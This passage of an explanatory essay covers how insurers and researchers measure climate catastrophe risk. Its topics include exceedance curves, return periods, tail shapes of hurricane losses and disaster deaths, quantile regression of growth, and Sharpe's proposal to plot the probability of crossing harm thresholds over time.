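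The curve therefore determines the average, but different curves can have the same average. A guaranteed loss of $278,000 every year has the same average as these five hurricanes, and so does a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of losing $278 million.

Insurers use two versions of the curve. The occurrence curve gives the chance that the largest single event in a year causes more than a given loss, and the aggregate curve gives the chance that all the year's events together do. The difference matters to an insurer buying reinsurance (insurance for insurers) because some contracts pay out on a single disaster and others on the year's total. In the actuarial article's simulation of ten years with ten losses each, year 3 has the second-largest single loss, but year 9 has the second-largest total. If two events in the same year are very unlikely, the curves are nearly the same. A finance ministry would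 usually want the aggregate curve, since three moderate disasters can strain a budget as much as one large one.

In Emanuel's portfolio, the loss in an ordinary year is a poor guide to the average. In the climate of the late twentieth century, the median annual loss was $12, while the average was $540 million. The worst 5% of years had an average loss of about $11 billion. Those years account for essentially the whole average, since 5% of $11 billion is $550 million. With moderate greenhouse gas emissions, the median rises to $4.2 million by the end of this century, the average to about $4 billion and the average of the worst 5% to $65 billion. Emanuel calls these increases highly uncertain. The future curve differs so much between the eight climate models that its range strongly overlaps with the historical one.

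A quiet year is therefore weak evidence that the danger has fallen. Recamara (2026) reported in *2026's calm cat year is luck, not a trend* that the reinsurer Swiss Re attributed 2026's low catastrophe losses to luck and warned that a $320 billion peak-loss scenario was still possible. Insurers should also prepare for average losses of $171 billion a year, according to a study covered by Rosanes (2026) in *Insurers must brace for $171 billion in annual cat losses, study finds*.

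### Return periods

Insurers and engineers often express an annual exceedance probability as a return period, which is 1 divided by the probability. A loss with a 1% chance of being exceeded each year has a return period of 100 years, so people call it a 1-in-100-year loss. The name can lead people to think that such a loss comes about once a century and that, after one, the next is a long way off.

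If years are independent, a 1-in-100-year flood loss has the same 1% chance of occurring every year, even the year after one occurs. The chance of avoiding such a loss for 30 years is then 0.99³⁰, or 74%, so someone with a 30-year mortgage has a 26% chance of experiencing at least one. Over a century, the chance is 63%.

A return period also applies to a particular place. If 100 towns each have a 1% annual chance of a severe flood, and their floods are independent, the chance that at least one town floods in a given year is 63%. Several "hundred-year floods" in different places in one year therefore do not show that the estimates were wrong.

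The estimates may still be wrong, because short records contain few rare events. A century of data will contain no 1-in-100-year loss about 37% of the time, exactly one about 37% of the time, and two or more about 26% of the time. An analyst who only counted these losses could conclude that the annual chance was zero, or that it was at least twice its true value.

Warming makes it even harder to estimate risk by counting past events, because a short record may miss the rare storms that dominate the average, while a longer one includes decades when the climate was different. Emanuel cites three studies of Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Harris County, Texas, in 2017. They estimated that the risk of a flood that large had risen by a factor of 1.5 to 6 over roughly the previous half century. A flood expected once in 100 years on average at the start of that period would be expected once in 17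 to 67 years by the end. Lui (2026) notes that catastrophe models typically rely on static historical data for tropical cyclones, and so may underestimate current and future risks.

### A 15% loss over 25 years

The same arithmetic can show what a damage curve leaves out for a national economy. Suppose a disaster would reduce a country's output by 15% for one year, after which output would return to normal. The chance of the disaster is 1% in the first year and rises evenly to 5% in year 25. The expected damage in each year is 15% multiplied by that year's chance.

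| Year | Chance of a 15% loss that year | Expected damage that year | Chance of at least one such loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.15% | 1% |
| 7 | 2% | 0.30% | 10% |
| 13 | 3% | 0.45% | 23% |
| 19 | 4% | 0.60% | 38% |
| 25 | 5% | 0.75% | 53% |

A damage curve would show only the third column, a smooth rise from 0.15% to 0.75% of output. The last column comes from the formula

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₅)

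where each p is the chance in one year. The country is slightly more likely than not to lose 15% of its output at least once in the 25 years, and has a 17% chance of doing so at least twice.

The formula assumes that years are independent, meaning that a bad year makes another neither more nor less likely. Without that assumption, the same annual chances could give very different answers. If a country could have at most one such disaster, its chance of having one would be 75%, the sum of the 25 annual chances. At the other extreme, if each annual figure were the chance that the economy had already become permanently 15% smaller, the chance of at least one bad year would be only 5%.

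Real disasters probably fall somewhere in between. If each one were a three-year drought, the same annual chances would mean about a third as many separate droughts, and the chance of at least one bad year would be about 24%. Clustering makes it less likely that any bad year occurs, but more likely that several come in a row, with the later ones arriving when reserves are already low. The damage curve is the same in all of these cases.

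*The Return of Adaptation to Extreme Weather* (Hong, Ng and Xu, 2025) provides some evidence against independence, using data on cyclones in 109 countries from 1980 to 2019. On average, a country had at least one cyclone landfall in about one year out of every 7.4. The data did not fit a constant rate, and unexpected cyclones were associated with more cyclones later. In the paper's model, people do not know whether their country's future climate will be mild or harsh, so an unexpected cyclone is evidence that the risk was higher than they thought.

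People can prepare once they learn how high their risk is. Hong and colleagues estimate that a cyclone lowers a typical country's growth by 0.90 percentage points when people there believe the annual risk is 30%, and by 0.83 points when they believe it is 80%. In these estimates, adaptation removes less than a tenth of the damage from each storm, far too little to offset a large rise in the number of storms.

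### US hurricane losses

The chance of an extreme loss depends on the shape of the loss distribution's tail, and hurricanes are among the few climate hazards for which researchers can simulate enough events to study it. In *Volatility in Tropical Cyclone Losses* (2026), Emanuel and Richard Dixon of the insurance firm OAK Global estimated annual wind losses in the continental United States by combining a large set of synthetic storms with property values and a damage function. The resulting distribution agreed with earlier estimates from historical records.

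The losses are described as "slim-tailed" because their tail is close to exponential, which is neither thin nor fat. Each time an event becomes ten times rarer, the loss grows by about the same amount if the tail is exponential, and by about the same factor if it is a fat Pareto tail. Suppose the 1-in-10-year loss is $50 billion and the 1-in-100-year loss is $150 billion. The 1-in-1,000-year loss would then be about $250 billion with an exponential tail and about $450 billion with a Pareto tail.

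| Return period | Loss with an exponential tail | Loss with a Pareto tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| 100 years | $150 billion | $150 billion |
| 1,000 years | $250 billion | $450 billion |
| 10,000 years | $350 billion | $1,350 billion |

Emanuel and Dixon also looked at what causes volatility, the variation in losses from year to year. The number of storms that form in the Atlantic each year contributes fairly little. Differences between individual storms and the uneven distribution of property contribute much more. Most of the coast has little property on it, so a small change in a storm's path can determine whether it hits a city. Swiss Re estimates that a storm like the 1926 Miami hurricane would now cause more than $200 billion in losses, according to Claims Journal's *100 Years After Miami Hurricane, Similar Storm Would Top $200B in Losses* (2026).

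Dixon and Emanuel (2026), in a conference abstract also called *Volatility in Tropical Cyclone Losses*, outlined a way to trace this variation. They would simulate several centuries, follow each season from the storms in the ocean to landfall and then to insured losses, and see where most of the differences arose. Comparing whole centuries is useful because average losses can differ quite a lot between two centuries by chance alone.

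The near-exponential tail counts against the idea that climate losses always have fat tails. It makes a finite average plausible, and researchers can estimate that average well with enough simulated storms. But the result covers only wind damage to property in one rich country, and leaves out flooding, deaths, and effects on the wider economy. Emanuel had earlier analyzed global cyclone damage since 1900, measuring each storm's damage as a share of world output. He found a distribution close to lognormal, which Weitzman counted as fat-tailed. The average loss was about fifteen times the median. The storms that contributed most to the average had a return period of about 65 years, roughly the longest the record could capture, so Emanuel thought the true average was probably higher.

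A curve for US hurricane losses also has to change as the climate does. Warmer seas make storms stronger, but raising the wind speeds in an event set can be difficult, so insurers often raise the annual rates of the strong storms instead. Sturgeon, Wilkie and Phibbs (2026), who work for the insurer MS Amlin, tested this shortcut in *Are Frequency Adjustments Underestimating the Impact of Climate Change on Hurricane Loss?* They first increased the wind speeds until major hurricanes were 20% more common. They then tried to reproduce the resulting losses by changing only the rates, keeping the total number of storms the same.

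Changing the rates by broad category gave significantly lower losses than changing the wind speeds. The category method applies the same change to the weakest and strongest storms in a category, while stronger winds increase the rate of the most extreme storms the most. For example, suppose the rate of storms above a given wind speed falls exponentially as that speed rises. If every storm's winds strengthen by the same percentage, enough to produce 20% more storms above 111 mph, there will be 29% more above 157 mph. Adjusting the rate of each event separately came closest to the target, but even that method could not add storms stronger than the strongest in the event set, which matter most at the far end of an exceedance curve.

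The size of the adjustment is uncertain too. In a survey of cyclone models cited by Hong and colleagues, the median projection is 13% more major cyclones with 2°C of warming than before industrialisation, and the projections range from slightly fewer to twice as many. An insurer can calculate an exceedance curve for each projection, but the storm simulations cannot show which projection is correct.

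### Combining hazards

A government would need to combine hurricanes with floods, heat, drought and crop failures. It could add up the average losses from each hazard, but generally not the losses at a given return period, because that total depends on whether the hazards strike in the same year, as it does with bad years in different regions. If two hazards each have a 1% annual chance of causing a $100 billion loss, the 1-in-100-year total is $100 billion if they are independent and $200 billion if they always coincide.

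Modellers therefore need to know whether extremes tend to occur together, which ordinary years may not reveal. This is called tail dependence. A severe El Niño, for instance, could cause drought on one continent and floods on another, and a separate catastrophe model for each would miss the connection. Cooke lists tail dependence as part of an "unholy trinity" of dangers for risk managers, along with fat tails and small correlations that build up across many policies.

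### Disaster deaths

Deaths from extreme weather seem to have a much fatter tail than US hurricane losses. Cyclone Nargis killed almost 140,000 people in Myanmar in 2008. That is more than twice the deaths from the other 675 deadly tropical cyclones of 2000 to 2025 combined, according to Down To Earth's *The coming years may bring catastrophic weather that could be ‘far worse’* (2026). Including Nargis at least triples the average deaths per storm.

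The comparison comes from a paper in *Nature Sustainability* by Tom Matthews of King's College London and colleagues. *The Deadliest Weather Is the Kind We Have Never Seen* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) summarises their calculations for heat. The European heatwave of 2003 killed around 70,000 people. Extending the curve of past deaths suggests that a heat disaster twice as rare would kill nearly 300,000. The estimate for a 1-in-500-year heat disaster ranges from about 200,000 deaths with the most cautious method to tens of millions with the crudest.

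Matthews and colleagues present these numbers as illustrations, and there are good reasons not to treat them as forecasts. If deaths quadruple each time the probability halves, the tail is a Pareto distribution with an exponent of about ½, which has no finite average. The pattern must break down somewhere, since the number of people is finite, but we can't tell where from past deaths. The cautious and crude estimates for the 1-in-500-year disaster also differ by a factor of about a hundred, even though both describe the present climate, and an exceedance curve drawn through either would look equally precise.

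These findings are compatible with Emanuel and Dixon's because deaths depend on warnings, shelter and medical care as well as on the weather, and one failure can leave a whole region unprotected. *Modeling the Impact of Climate Change on Extreme Weather Losses* (Ranson, Tarquinio and Lew, 2016) reviewed the research on disasters and found that growth in income and population raises financial losses, while deaths are lower in more developed countries. The methods also differ, since Emanuel and Dixon simulated storms that have never happened, while Matthews and colleagues extended a curve beyond the disasters on record.

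Physical models can help check an extrapolation. Even in today's climate, temperatures in Paris, London and Frankfurt could peak about 10°C higher than in 2003, which is hotter than older adults' bodies can typically tolerate. About three million people over 65 live in those cities. These figures suggest that a heatwave could kill more people than the one in 2003 did, but they don't give the probability of such a heatwave or the number who would die.

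Matthews and colleagues also worry about disasters that no event set includes. Planners often start with a past event and make it worse, so they can miss unfamiliar combinations, such as a cyclone during a lethal heatwave, when it is too hot to evacuate safely. The paper recommends starting with an outcome, such as a million deaths, and asking what could physically cause it. This could reveal important gaps in a catastrophe model, but analysts would still have little basis for estimating the new events' annual rates.

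Records for individual regions contain even less data. Storm Daniel, which struck Libya in 2023, was Africa's deadliest storm on record. A study described in UChicago News' *What decades of data reveal about climate disaster deaths* estimates that a flood or storm that deadly should strike Africa only once every few centuries. That estimate depends heavily on the curve the researchers fitted, because no African disaster record goes back that far.

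### Growth at risk

There is no catastrophe model for a whole economy, because nobody has a list of every event that could reduce GDP together with its annual rate. Some economists instead look for changes in the worst years of economic growth, mainly using quantile regression. An ordinary regression estimates how temperature affects average growth, while a quantile regression can estimate its effect on the 10th percentile, the growth rate that a country falls below in one year out of ten. The fitting method gives the distance to observations below the estimated line nine times as much weight as the distance to those above it, which leaves about a tenth of the observations below the line.

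Kiley (2024), in *Growth at Risk From Climate Change*, applied this approach to 124 countries from 1961 to 2010. The main equation for each percentile is

growth = country effect + year effect + country trend + aT + bT²

where T is the country's average temperature that year. The country effect removes lasting differences between places, such as the fact that hot countries tend to be poorer. The year effect removes worldwide booms and recessions, and the trend allows growth in each country to change gradually. What remains is a comparison between unusually hot and unusually cool years in the same country.

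Kiley, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, found that temperature affected the 10th percentile of economic growth at least 50% more than the middle of the distribution. Suppose annual growth follows a bell curve with an average of 2% and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The chance that output falls by more than 8% in a year is then 0.6%. If heat lowers average growth by one point without changing the spread, that chance doubles to 1.2%. If heat lowers the average by one point and the 10th percentile by 1.5 points, the spread widens and the chance rises to 2.0%. An analysis of average growth would show the same one-point effect in both cases.

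Kiley's estimates do not cover years that rare. The 10th percentile describes a year that comes once a decade, and the dataset has at most 6,200 observations, so only about 60 fall in the worst 1%. Many of the most extreme growth figures coincide with civil wars or political upheaval, such as those in Liberia and Rwanda in the 1990s. Kiley does not identify the mechanism behind the result, although the effect on downside risk was especially strong in agriculture. The study also infers the effects of climate change from changes in weather, which could mislead if people adapt to lasting warmth.

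Barker rejects the result, calling Kiley's model "hopelessly flawed". Kiley had added tests of how extreme observations and different equations affect the result, but Barker considers them inadequate. In Barker's own tests, changing the equation and removing outliers altered the size and even the sign of the effects. This is a serious problem for using the coefficients to calculate the chance of a very bad year. Removing outliers automatically is hard to justify in a study of extremes, because they may be the years of most interest. But if a few civil wars produce the result, it is weak evidence about the effect of heat.

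### The largest disaster losses

Quantile regression can also show whether damage from the costliest disasters is changing faster than damage from ordinary ones. *Evidence for sharp increase in the economic damages of extreme natural disasters* (Coronese, Lamperti and colleagues, 2019) used data on individual disasters to estimate how different percentiles of damage changed over time. Extreme damage showed a large and statistically significant increase, which was larger at higher percentiles, although the trend in average damage was hard to detect. The risk of extreme damage rose more in temperate areas than in tropical ones.

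An economist who tested only the average could therefore have missed the increase. But the percentiles describe the damage from a single disaster, and the chance of a very bad year also depends on how many disasters happen. If floods become twice as common while every percentile of damage per flood stays the same, the annual chance that at least one flood's damage exceeds a high threshold nearly doubles.

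A trend over time is also not necessarily a climate trend. Losses can increase because people build more in dangerous places, and researchers disagree about how to adjust for this. Ranson and colleagues use a formula that separates the influences:

D = α × (Y/Y₀)^λ × (P/P₀)^π × (1 + τ)^ΔT

D is the damage in a region and α is the average damage there in a base year. Y is income, P is population and ΔT is the change in temperature. A zero marks base-year values. The exponents λ (lambda) and π (not the circle constant here) measure how strongly damage responds to income and population, and τ (tau) is the proportional increase in damage for each degree of warming.

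The choice of λ can determine whether adjusted losses rise or fall. Suppose income triples over several decades and recorded losses rise 2.4 times, while population stays the same. If losses grow in proportion to income, so that λ is 1, adjusted losses have fallen by 20%. If λ is 0.5, income growth accounts for only a 1.7-fold increase, and adjusted losses have risen by 39%. Many studies divide losses by GDP, which assumes that a richer society has proportionally more to lose and is no better protected.

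Population raises a similar problem. In *The Changing Tropical Cyclone Risk Landscape*, Emanuel (2024) calculates that damage from weather disasters has increased by 270% since 1970 relative to world output, while the population of regions prone to tropical cyclones has grown by about 200%. Emanuel suggests climate change may have contributed to the difference. If damage rose in proportion to that population, population growth would have tripled it, leaving an increase of about 23% to explain. But the comparison is rough, because the damage figure includes droughts, floods and wildfires, many of them outside cyclone regions.

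Coronese and colleagues found that their results held up when they changed the control variables and the period studied. That makes the increase in extreme losses more credible, but controls for national income or population cannot fully account for where people have built. The greater increase in temperate areas might be partly due to their lack of preparation. Hong and colleagues found that countries with little experience of extreme weather suffer more damage from each event.

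The records themselves have also changed. In 2003, EM-DAT, one of the main international disaster databases, adopted a new recording method that led to more disasters being reported. Ranson and colleagues note that it sometimes lists a loss of zero when nobody assessed the damage. Missing records can exaggerate a trend in extremes, but they can also hide part of a real increase. If older records omit many small disasters, the later addition of small ones lowers the upper percentiles of damage. Coronese and colleagues simulated underreporting and concluded that it may have made their estimates too low.

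## The case for reporting probabilities year by year

Most insurance contracts last a year, so an insurer mainly needs an exceedance curve for the year ahead. A government deciding how fast to cut emissions, or how high to build a sea wall, needs to know how that curve will change over decades. Sharpe (2019), in *Telling the boiling frog what he needs to know*, argued that researchers should ask what people most want to avoid, then plot its probability over time.

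### Fixing the impact

A climate risk has a probability, an impact and a time. A single line on a graph can show how two of these vary together, so the third must be held fixed. Earthquake risk in Chile hardly changes over time, so it makes sense to fix the period and plot the size of earthquakes against their frequency. Climate risk grows over time, so a graph for 2100 alone, which is an arbitrary year, leaves out the worse risks in 2150.

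Sharpe thinks fixing the probability is no better. Most climate graphs show the most likely outcome in each year, but the biggest risk could have a probability of 1%, 5% or 63%. Impact, however, sometimes has natural thresholds, such as a building collapsing, an insurer being unable to pay its claims, or a worker dying. Regulators set a maximum acceptable probability for each of these. Sharpe accepts that the probability they choose is arbitrary, though the outcome it applies to is not. Probability also runs only from 0 to 1, so no risk can go off the top of the graph.

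A frog told that the water will be 2°C warmer in five minutes, give or take a degree or two, may see no reason to move. It would probably jump if told that its chance of boiling to death was 1% in five minutes and 100% in twenty. As the climate equivalent of boiling, Sharpe used 7°C of warming, at which parts of the world could become too hot and humid for the human body. Jason Lowe and Dan Bernie had calculated the chance of exceeding 7°C with very high emissions. It stays low this century, then climbs quickly to above 50%. A graph that stopped in 2100 would leave out that climb, which is the most important part. Somaiya and Holden mention that emissions that high now look implausible, but a graph that stops too early can still leave out the largest risks.

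Sharpe admits that fixing the impact at one threshold can also hide risks, if a worse outcome lies beyond it. Plotting a separate line for each of several thresholds avoids most of this problem.

He also counted the figures in the IPCC's 2014 report on climate impacts. Roughly 26 contained graphs of impact over time, including eight that used a stand-in for time such as temperature, and about as many contained maps. Only four contained graphs of probability over time, and he read two sequences of maps as showing the same thing. Three of those six used a threshold with a clear physical meaning, two for coral bleaching and one for days above 40°C in Australia. In the IPCC's later special report on 1.5°C of warming, four of 17 relevant figures showed probability over time, one of which used a clear physical threshold.

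These counts are on the high side because Sharpe treated proportions, such as the share of reefs at risk, as probabilities. They are also old, and Claudia Tebaldi, a climate scientist who reviewed the paper, told Sharpe that she was helping to write a chapter on impact thresholds for the IPCC's next assessment.

### Lasting conditions and bad years

Sharpe's thresholds come in six kinds.

| Kind of threshold | Example |
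|---|---|
| Physical | The sea level that puts an island under water |
| Biophysical | Heat and humidity that people, or a crop, cannot tolerate |
| Biochemical | The acidity at which a shellfish cannot form a shell |
| Socioeconomic | The sea level at which moving a city costs less than protecting it |
| Experiential | A heatwave as bad as Europe's in 2003 |
| Political | The 2°C limit on warming |

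Many of these are lasting conditions. Once the sea has covered an island, it will stay there for as long as anyone is likely to plan. The probability for 2100 is therefore the chance that the sea has crossed the threshold by 2100, and the line never falls. After a national loss of more than 15% of output, however, output may recover the following year. The annual probability of such a loss can fall as well as rise, for instance if the country builds better defences.

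A graph's label therefore has to specify whether each figure is the chance that something has happened by a given year or the chance that it happens in that year. If a graph shows 10% for every year of a decade, the chance of crossing a permanent threshold by the end is still about 10%, but the chance of at least one single-year loss is 65% if the years are independent.

Governments would use the two kinds of graph differently. A graph of the probability that a permanent threshold has been crossed by each year would help them set deadlines. If a flood barrier takes 30 years to plan and build, and a city will accept a 5% chance of finishing too late, work has to start 30 years before that probability reaches 5%. A graph of losses that come and go would help governments plan reserves or insurance instead.

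### London and Belém

In the *Nature* article *We need a global assessment of avoidable climate change risks*, Stott, Lo and colleagues (2026), including Sharpe, applied Sharpe's method to flooding in London and heat in the Brazilian city of Belém. They pointed out that no international body had commissioned a global assessment of climate risks. They suggested that the UN Secretary-General could appoint a council to produce one and update it about every five years.

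In the London example, the Thames Barrier system can cope with peak water levels up to 3 metres higher. Stott and colleagues assumed that stronger storm surges would use up half a metre of this, leaving 2.5 metres for the rise in average sea level. They then used 450,000 simulations of global sea level to estimate the chance of exceeding that limit over time, assuming that the sea at London rises by about the global average. For high emissions, they scaled down results from simulations of an even more extreme scenario.

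They also plotted a "plausible worst case", using simulations in which Antarctic ice cliffs become unstable and the sea rises much faster after 2100. In that case, the sea at London rises by more than 5 metres by 2150, which is beyond the suggested limit for flood defences. By 2200 it has risen by more than 10 metres, and the area at risk of flooding has tripled.

Nobody has a well-founded probability that the ice cliffs will behave this way. The worst-case line assumes they will, so a figure of 90% on it would mean a 90% chance under that assumption. Stott and colleagues drew this line separately, so readers can see how much depends on a disputed process in Antarctica.

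The Belém example combines models instead of separating them. The threshold is more than seven days a year with a wet-bulb temperature of at least 29°C. Wet-bulb temperature, measured with a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, indicates how well sweat can cool the body. Published estimates of the human limit range from 26 to 31°C, and Stott and colleagues used the midpoint. The chance of passing the threshold stays near zero all century with low emissions, but rises sharply from mid-century with high emissions.

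To get these probabilities, they fitted a bell curve to the results of three climate models for each year. A model with medium sensitivity supplied the average number of dangerous days, a less sensitive one supplied the minimum, and a more sensitive one supplied the maximum. But a bell curve has no minimum or maximum, so the analyst has to decide how far from the centre to place the outer models. Suppose the three models give 2, 10 and 18 dangerous days in some future year. If the outer two are two standard deviations from the average, the chance of more than seven days is 77%. At one standard deviation it is 65%, and at three it is 87%. All these probabilities depend on how the analyst turned the spread between three models into a curve, and they are not measured frequencies of hot years in Belém.

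Stott and colleagues describe their probabilities as illustrative and state in the supplementary material that, for both sea level and heat, "precise probabilities cannot currently be robustly quantified". This caveat applies more strongly to Belém, where the sharp rise in the line could be partly due to the choice of three models.

### The chance of a given economic loss

Jones and Yohe (2008), in *Applying risk analytic techniques to the integrated assessment of climate policy benefits*, had already calculated the chance of exceeding different levels of economic damage. They drew more than 60,000 random combinations of climate sensitivity and heating from greenhouse gases to get a distribution of warming in 2100. For a damage function that always rises with temperature, the next step is simple:

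P(D > x) = P(T > Tₓ)

D is the loss, T is warming, and Tₓ is the warming at which the damage function reaches a loss of x. The chance of losing more than 10% of output is therefore the chance that warming exceeds the level that causes a 10% loss.

That temperature depends on the damage function. Jones and Yohe used four, all of which give a 3% loss at 3°C of warming since 1990. A straight line reaches a 10% loss at 10°C, a quadratic curve at about 5.5°C and a cubic curve at about 4.5°C. The fourth adds a sudden jump in damage. With this function and the range of scenarios that included the highest emissions, the chance of losing roughly 15% or more of world output in 2100 was about 10%.

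Jones and Yohe also reported the average losses. The columns show results for two ranges of emissions scenarios with different upper limits.

| Damage function | Average loss in 2100, lower upper limit | Average loss in 2100, highest upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Quadratic | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| Cubic | 2.6% | 5.5% |
| With a sudden jump | 3.2% | 9.4% |

Jones and Yohe then modelled a cut in emissions of a billion tonnes of carbon a year from 2010 to 2100. In the range with the highest emissions, the cut reduced the average loss by 0.1 percentage points when damage followed a straight line and by 0.7 points when it jumped suddenly. They concluded that cutting emissions removes the most damaging outcomes first.

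The same format works for harm without a price. They found it nearly certain that more than 80% of the coral reefs would be lost by 2100, which can't be inferred from the GDP figures. They plotted reef loss and economic loss on separate graphs instead of adding them together, and offered the method as an alternative to formal cost-benefit analysis.

Their graphs fix the year, which Sharpe objected to, although they note that 2100 is not special and that the calculation would work for any year. Repeating it for every year would give a graph like Sharpe's, but that graph would not show how often bad years occur. The damage functions are smooth, so the probabilities come from uncertainty about how much the world will warm, much like those in the Congressional Budget Office's distribution.

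### Who chooses the threshold?

Sharpe thought the biggest obstacle to his approach was that it had to begin with a subjective question about what to avoid. Tebaldi pressed him on this in the published exchange with reviewers, *Telling the Boiling Frog What He Needs to Know* (2019). She thought the method made sense for specific studies but was far from straightforward for a national or global assessment, where different thresholds matter in different places. She also wanted him to state clearly that no global temperature separates safety from disaster.

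Sharpe accepted both points but replied that almost any defensible threshold is better than none, and that a collection of local thresholds can still be useful to a national government. He gave the example of an American city whose officials worried about a particular amount of rain because it would make the sewers overflow. Researchers plotted how the chance of sewage in the streets would change over time, and one of them told Sharpe that no other advice had made such a strong impression on the city's officials.

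This reply works for sewers, but a loss of national output has no such natural break, and little changes between a 14% loss and a 16% loss. A finance ministry could look for a meaningful threshold by asking how large a loss would exhaust its reserves or stop it from borrowing, much as a regulator asks when an insurer would fail. The answer would still be partly a judgement, and an official who had already seen the curve could pick a threshold that made it look alarming or harmless. Publishing results for several thresholds makes this harder. It would also help in Belém, where lowering the threshold by one degree would bring the crossing forward by about 33 years if peak wet-bulb temperatures rose by 0.3°C a decade.

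Officials want to avoid some outcomes that no climate model can predict. A commenter in the same exchange described a briefing on Atlantic currents for members of the European Parliament, whose most pressing question was what the research meant for refugees crossing the Mediterranean.

There is also little evidence that this format leads to better decisions. Besides the sewer story, Sharpe mentions a 2015 climate conference where the audience voted a presentation using the approach the second most valuable of about 30. Neither shows that officials act differently when they see a rising probability instead of a damage curve.

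### Why the average is still necessary

Cost-benefit analysis cannot use the chance of crossing one threshold, because that figure does not measure how far the loss exceeds the threshold. Suppose a country has a 5% chance of losing 60% of its output in a given year. One policy lowers the chance to 4%. Another leaves it at 5% but reduces the loss to 20%. Only the first policy would change a graph of the chance of losing more than 15%, yet it lowers the expected loss by 0.6 percentage points, while the second lowers it by 2 points.

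Governments still need expected damage, especially for the social cost of carbon, which depends on how one more tonne of emissions changes the average. A threshold graph is therefore a poor substitute for an average, but that is no reason to publish only the average. A modeller with the whole exceedance curve for a year can provide both, because the area under the curve is the average. Jones and Yohe published averages alongside their probabilities, and Sharpe did not propose replacing other kinds of climate research.

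### False precision

David Stainforth, the other reviewer, had the more serious worry that if funders ask for the probability of a particular outcome, researchers may make whatever assumptions will produce one. Those who think nobody can answer the question yet will not apply for the money, so the published answers would come mainly from the people most willing to give a number, and would tend to be overconfident. Stainforth also expected that researchers would usually get their probabilities by counting results from a collection of computer models, without checking how reliable such a count is.

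Sharpe conceded much of this. The temperature graphs in his paper came from models that left out some of the feedbacks that speed up warming, and when the same researchers included them, the probability of reaching a given temperature was substantially higher. He agreed that his approach would not solve every problem. He suggested that funders ask for a rigorous assessment of a risk instead of the answer to a narrow question. That might help, though those funders will probably still expect a graph.

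Sharpe's better answer was that a probability can be expressed in words rather than as a number. The IPCC has used terms such as "very unlikely" and "possible" for abrupt changes in the climate, and the British government rates the threat of terrorism on a scale from "low" to "critical". He suggested that researchers could show how such ratings change over time. But the two scales differ more than he implies, because the IPCC defines many of its terms by numbers, so using them still means making a rough numerical estimate. The terrorism scale doesn't require one, so it is closer to what Knight's distinction requires when no sound probability exists.

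Tebaldi pointed out that Sharpe's example graphs were all single lines with no shading to show uncertainty, which could mislead readers. Sharpe responded by adding a sentence about shaded bands, but it refers to graphs of impact over time, and his probability graphs also show single lines without shading.

Some researchers are more confident about estimating these probabilities. Mercure and Abrams (2026), in *The Profitable Market for Climate Risk-Washing*, write that most countries face a growing annual chance of a disaster like the 2022 floods in Pakistan, which absorbed 30% of public finance. They also compare financial shocks, such as a sudden fall in the value of oil-related assets, to earthquakes, because nobody can predict the size of the next one but researchers can estimate how often each size occurs. Sharpe used earthquakes as his example of a risk that does not change over time.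 The same reasoning would be weaker for floods and heatwaves, because past frequencies are a poorer guide when the climate is warming. They are already a poor guide to the rarest events, such as the heat disasters that King's Global Affairs described.

### Expert judgement

*Recalibrating Climate Risk*, a February 2026 report, addresses the problem of false precision. The University of Exeter led the work in partnership with the think tank Carbon Tracker. It drew on the opinions of 68 climate scientists from twelve countries, according to the news site Common Dreams. Carbon Tracker's summary advises modellers to publish ranges and assumptions instead of a single best estimate, and to warn readers where their models may break down. The investment publication Net Zero Investor highlighted a related finding, that models driven by average temperature provide little information about the probability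 of extreme losses.

The report rests on structured expert judgement, so it shows what climate scientists think economic models leave out, but does not measure the missing losses. Climate scientists know more than economists about heatwaves and ice sheets, but not necessarily about how quickly an economy recovers from them. Mercure and Baricuatro (2026), in *Transition risks are also fat-tailed*, warn that expert judgement can be systematically biased because specialists tend to think their own subject is the most important. They were writing about the financial risks of moving away from fossil fuels, but the warning applies here too. The advice to publish ranges is sound even if the scientists were too pessimistic, because it does not depend on the size of the missing losses.

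### Worst cases and likely harm

A graph of the worst outcome may also draw attention away from harm that is much more likely. Someone who plans for the loss of London might neglect the elderly people who will die in next summer's heat. Stott and colleagues want public health and security experts involved partly for this reason. They think that scientists worry most about false alarms and risk managers about missing a disaster, and they hope that the two groups together will be neither too cautious nor too alarmist.

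Sharpe's experience suggests that researchers had been neglecting the worst outcomes. When governments met to approve the summary of the IPCC's 2014 impacts report, he was on the British delegation and asked why the summary did not mention that some places might become too hot for people to survive. The lead authors told him that a finding needed support from at least two studies. Of the more than 12,000 papers cited in the full report, only one addressed that question, while by his count nine dealt with European ski resorts and thirteen with European grapes and wine.

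The approach can also cover harms other than catastrophes, including ones that many people alive today will see, such as a heatwave like the one in 2003 or an overflowing sewer. Unlike a description of the worst case, a probability line shows when a disaster is unlikely as well as when it becomes likely.

That advantage disappears if the probability is left out. In a draft figure caption in their accepted manuscript, Stott and colleagues wrote that with high emissions, three out of four people in South America "will face" intolerable humid heat by 2100. They explain in the methods section that this number comes from one unusually sensitive climate model, which they chose to illustrate a plausible worst case.

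### Two models that disagree

The hardest objection, which comes from Knight, is that an exceedance probability is a statement of risk, so reporting one for each year assumes that someone can measure it. Suppose two equally credible models give the annual chance of losing more than 15% of output as 0% and 20%, every year for 30 years, with each year independent of the others.

If one model puts the chance of such a loss at 0% a year and another puts it at 20%, the average is 10% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one loss in 30 years is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. Calculating the 30-year chance separately for each model gives 0% and 1 − 0.8³⁰, or almost 100%, which average to 50%.

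| | Average the annual chances first | Keep the models apart, then average |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a severe loss next year | 10% | 10% |
| Expected number of severe losses in 30 years | 3 | 3 |
| Chance of at least one in 30 years | 96% | 50% |
| Chance of five or more in 30 years | 18% | 37% |

Both analysts would graph the annual probability as a flat line at 10%. They would also draw the same damage curve, because the expected loss from these events is the same every year. If one of the models is right and nobody knows which, the 96% is a mistake, because it treats each year as an independent draw when a wrong model would be wrong in all 30 years.

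Keeping the models separate also lets analysts learn from new evidence. Suppose ten years pass without a severe loss. The analyst who averaged the models at the start still puts the annual chance of a severe loss at 10%. The analyst who kept them separate now gives the 20% model a weight of about one in ten, so the annual chance has fallen to about 2%. A single severe loss would rule out the 0% model and raise the annual chance to 20%.

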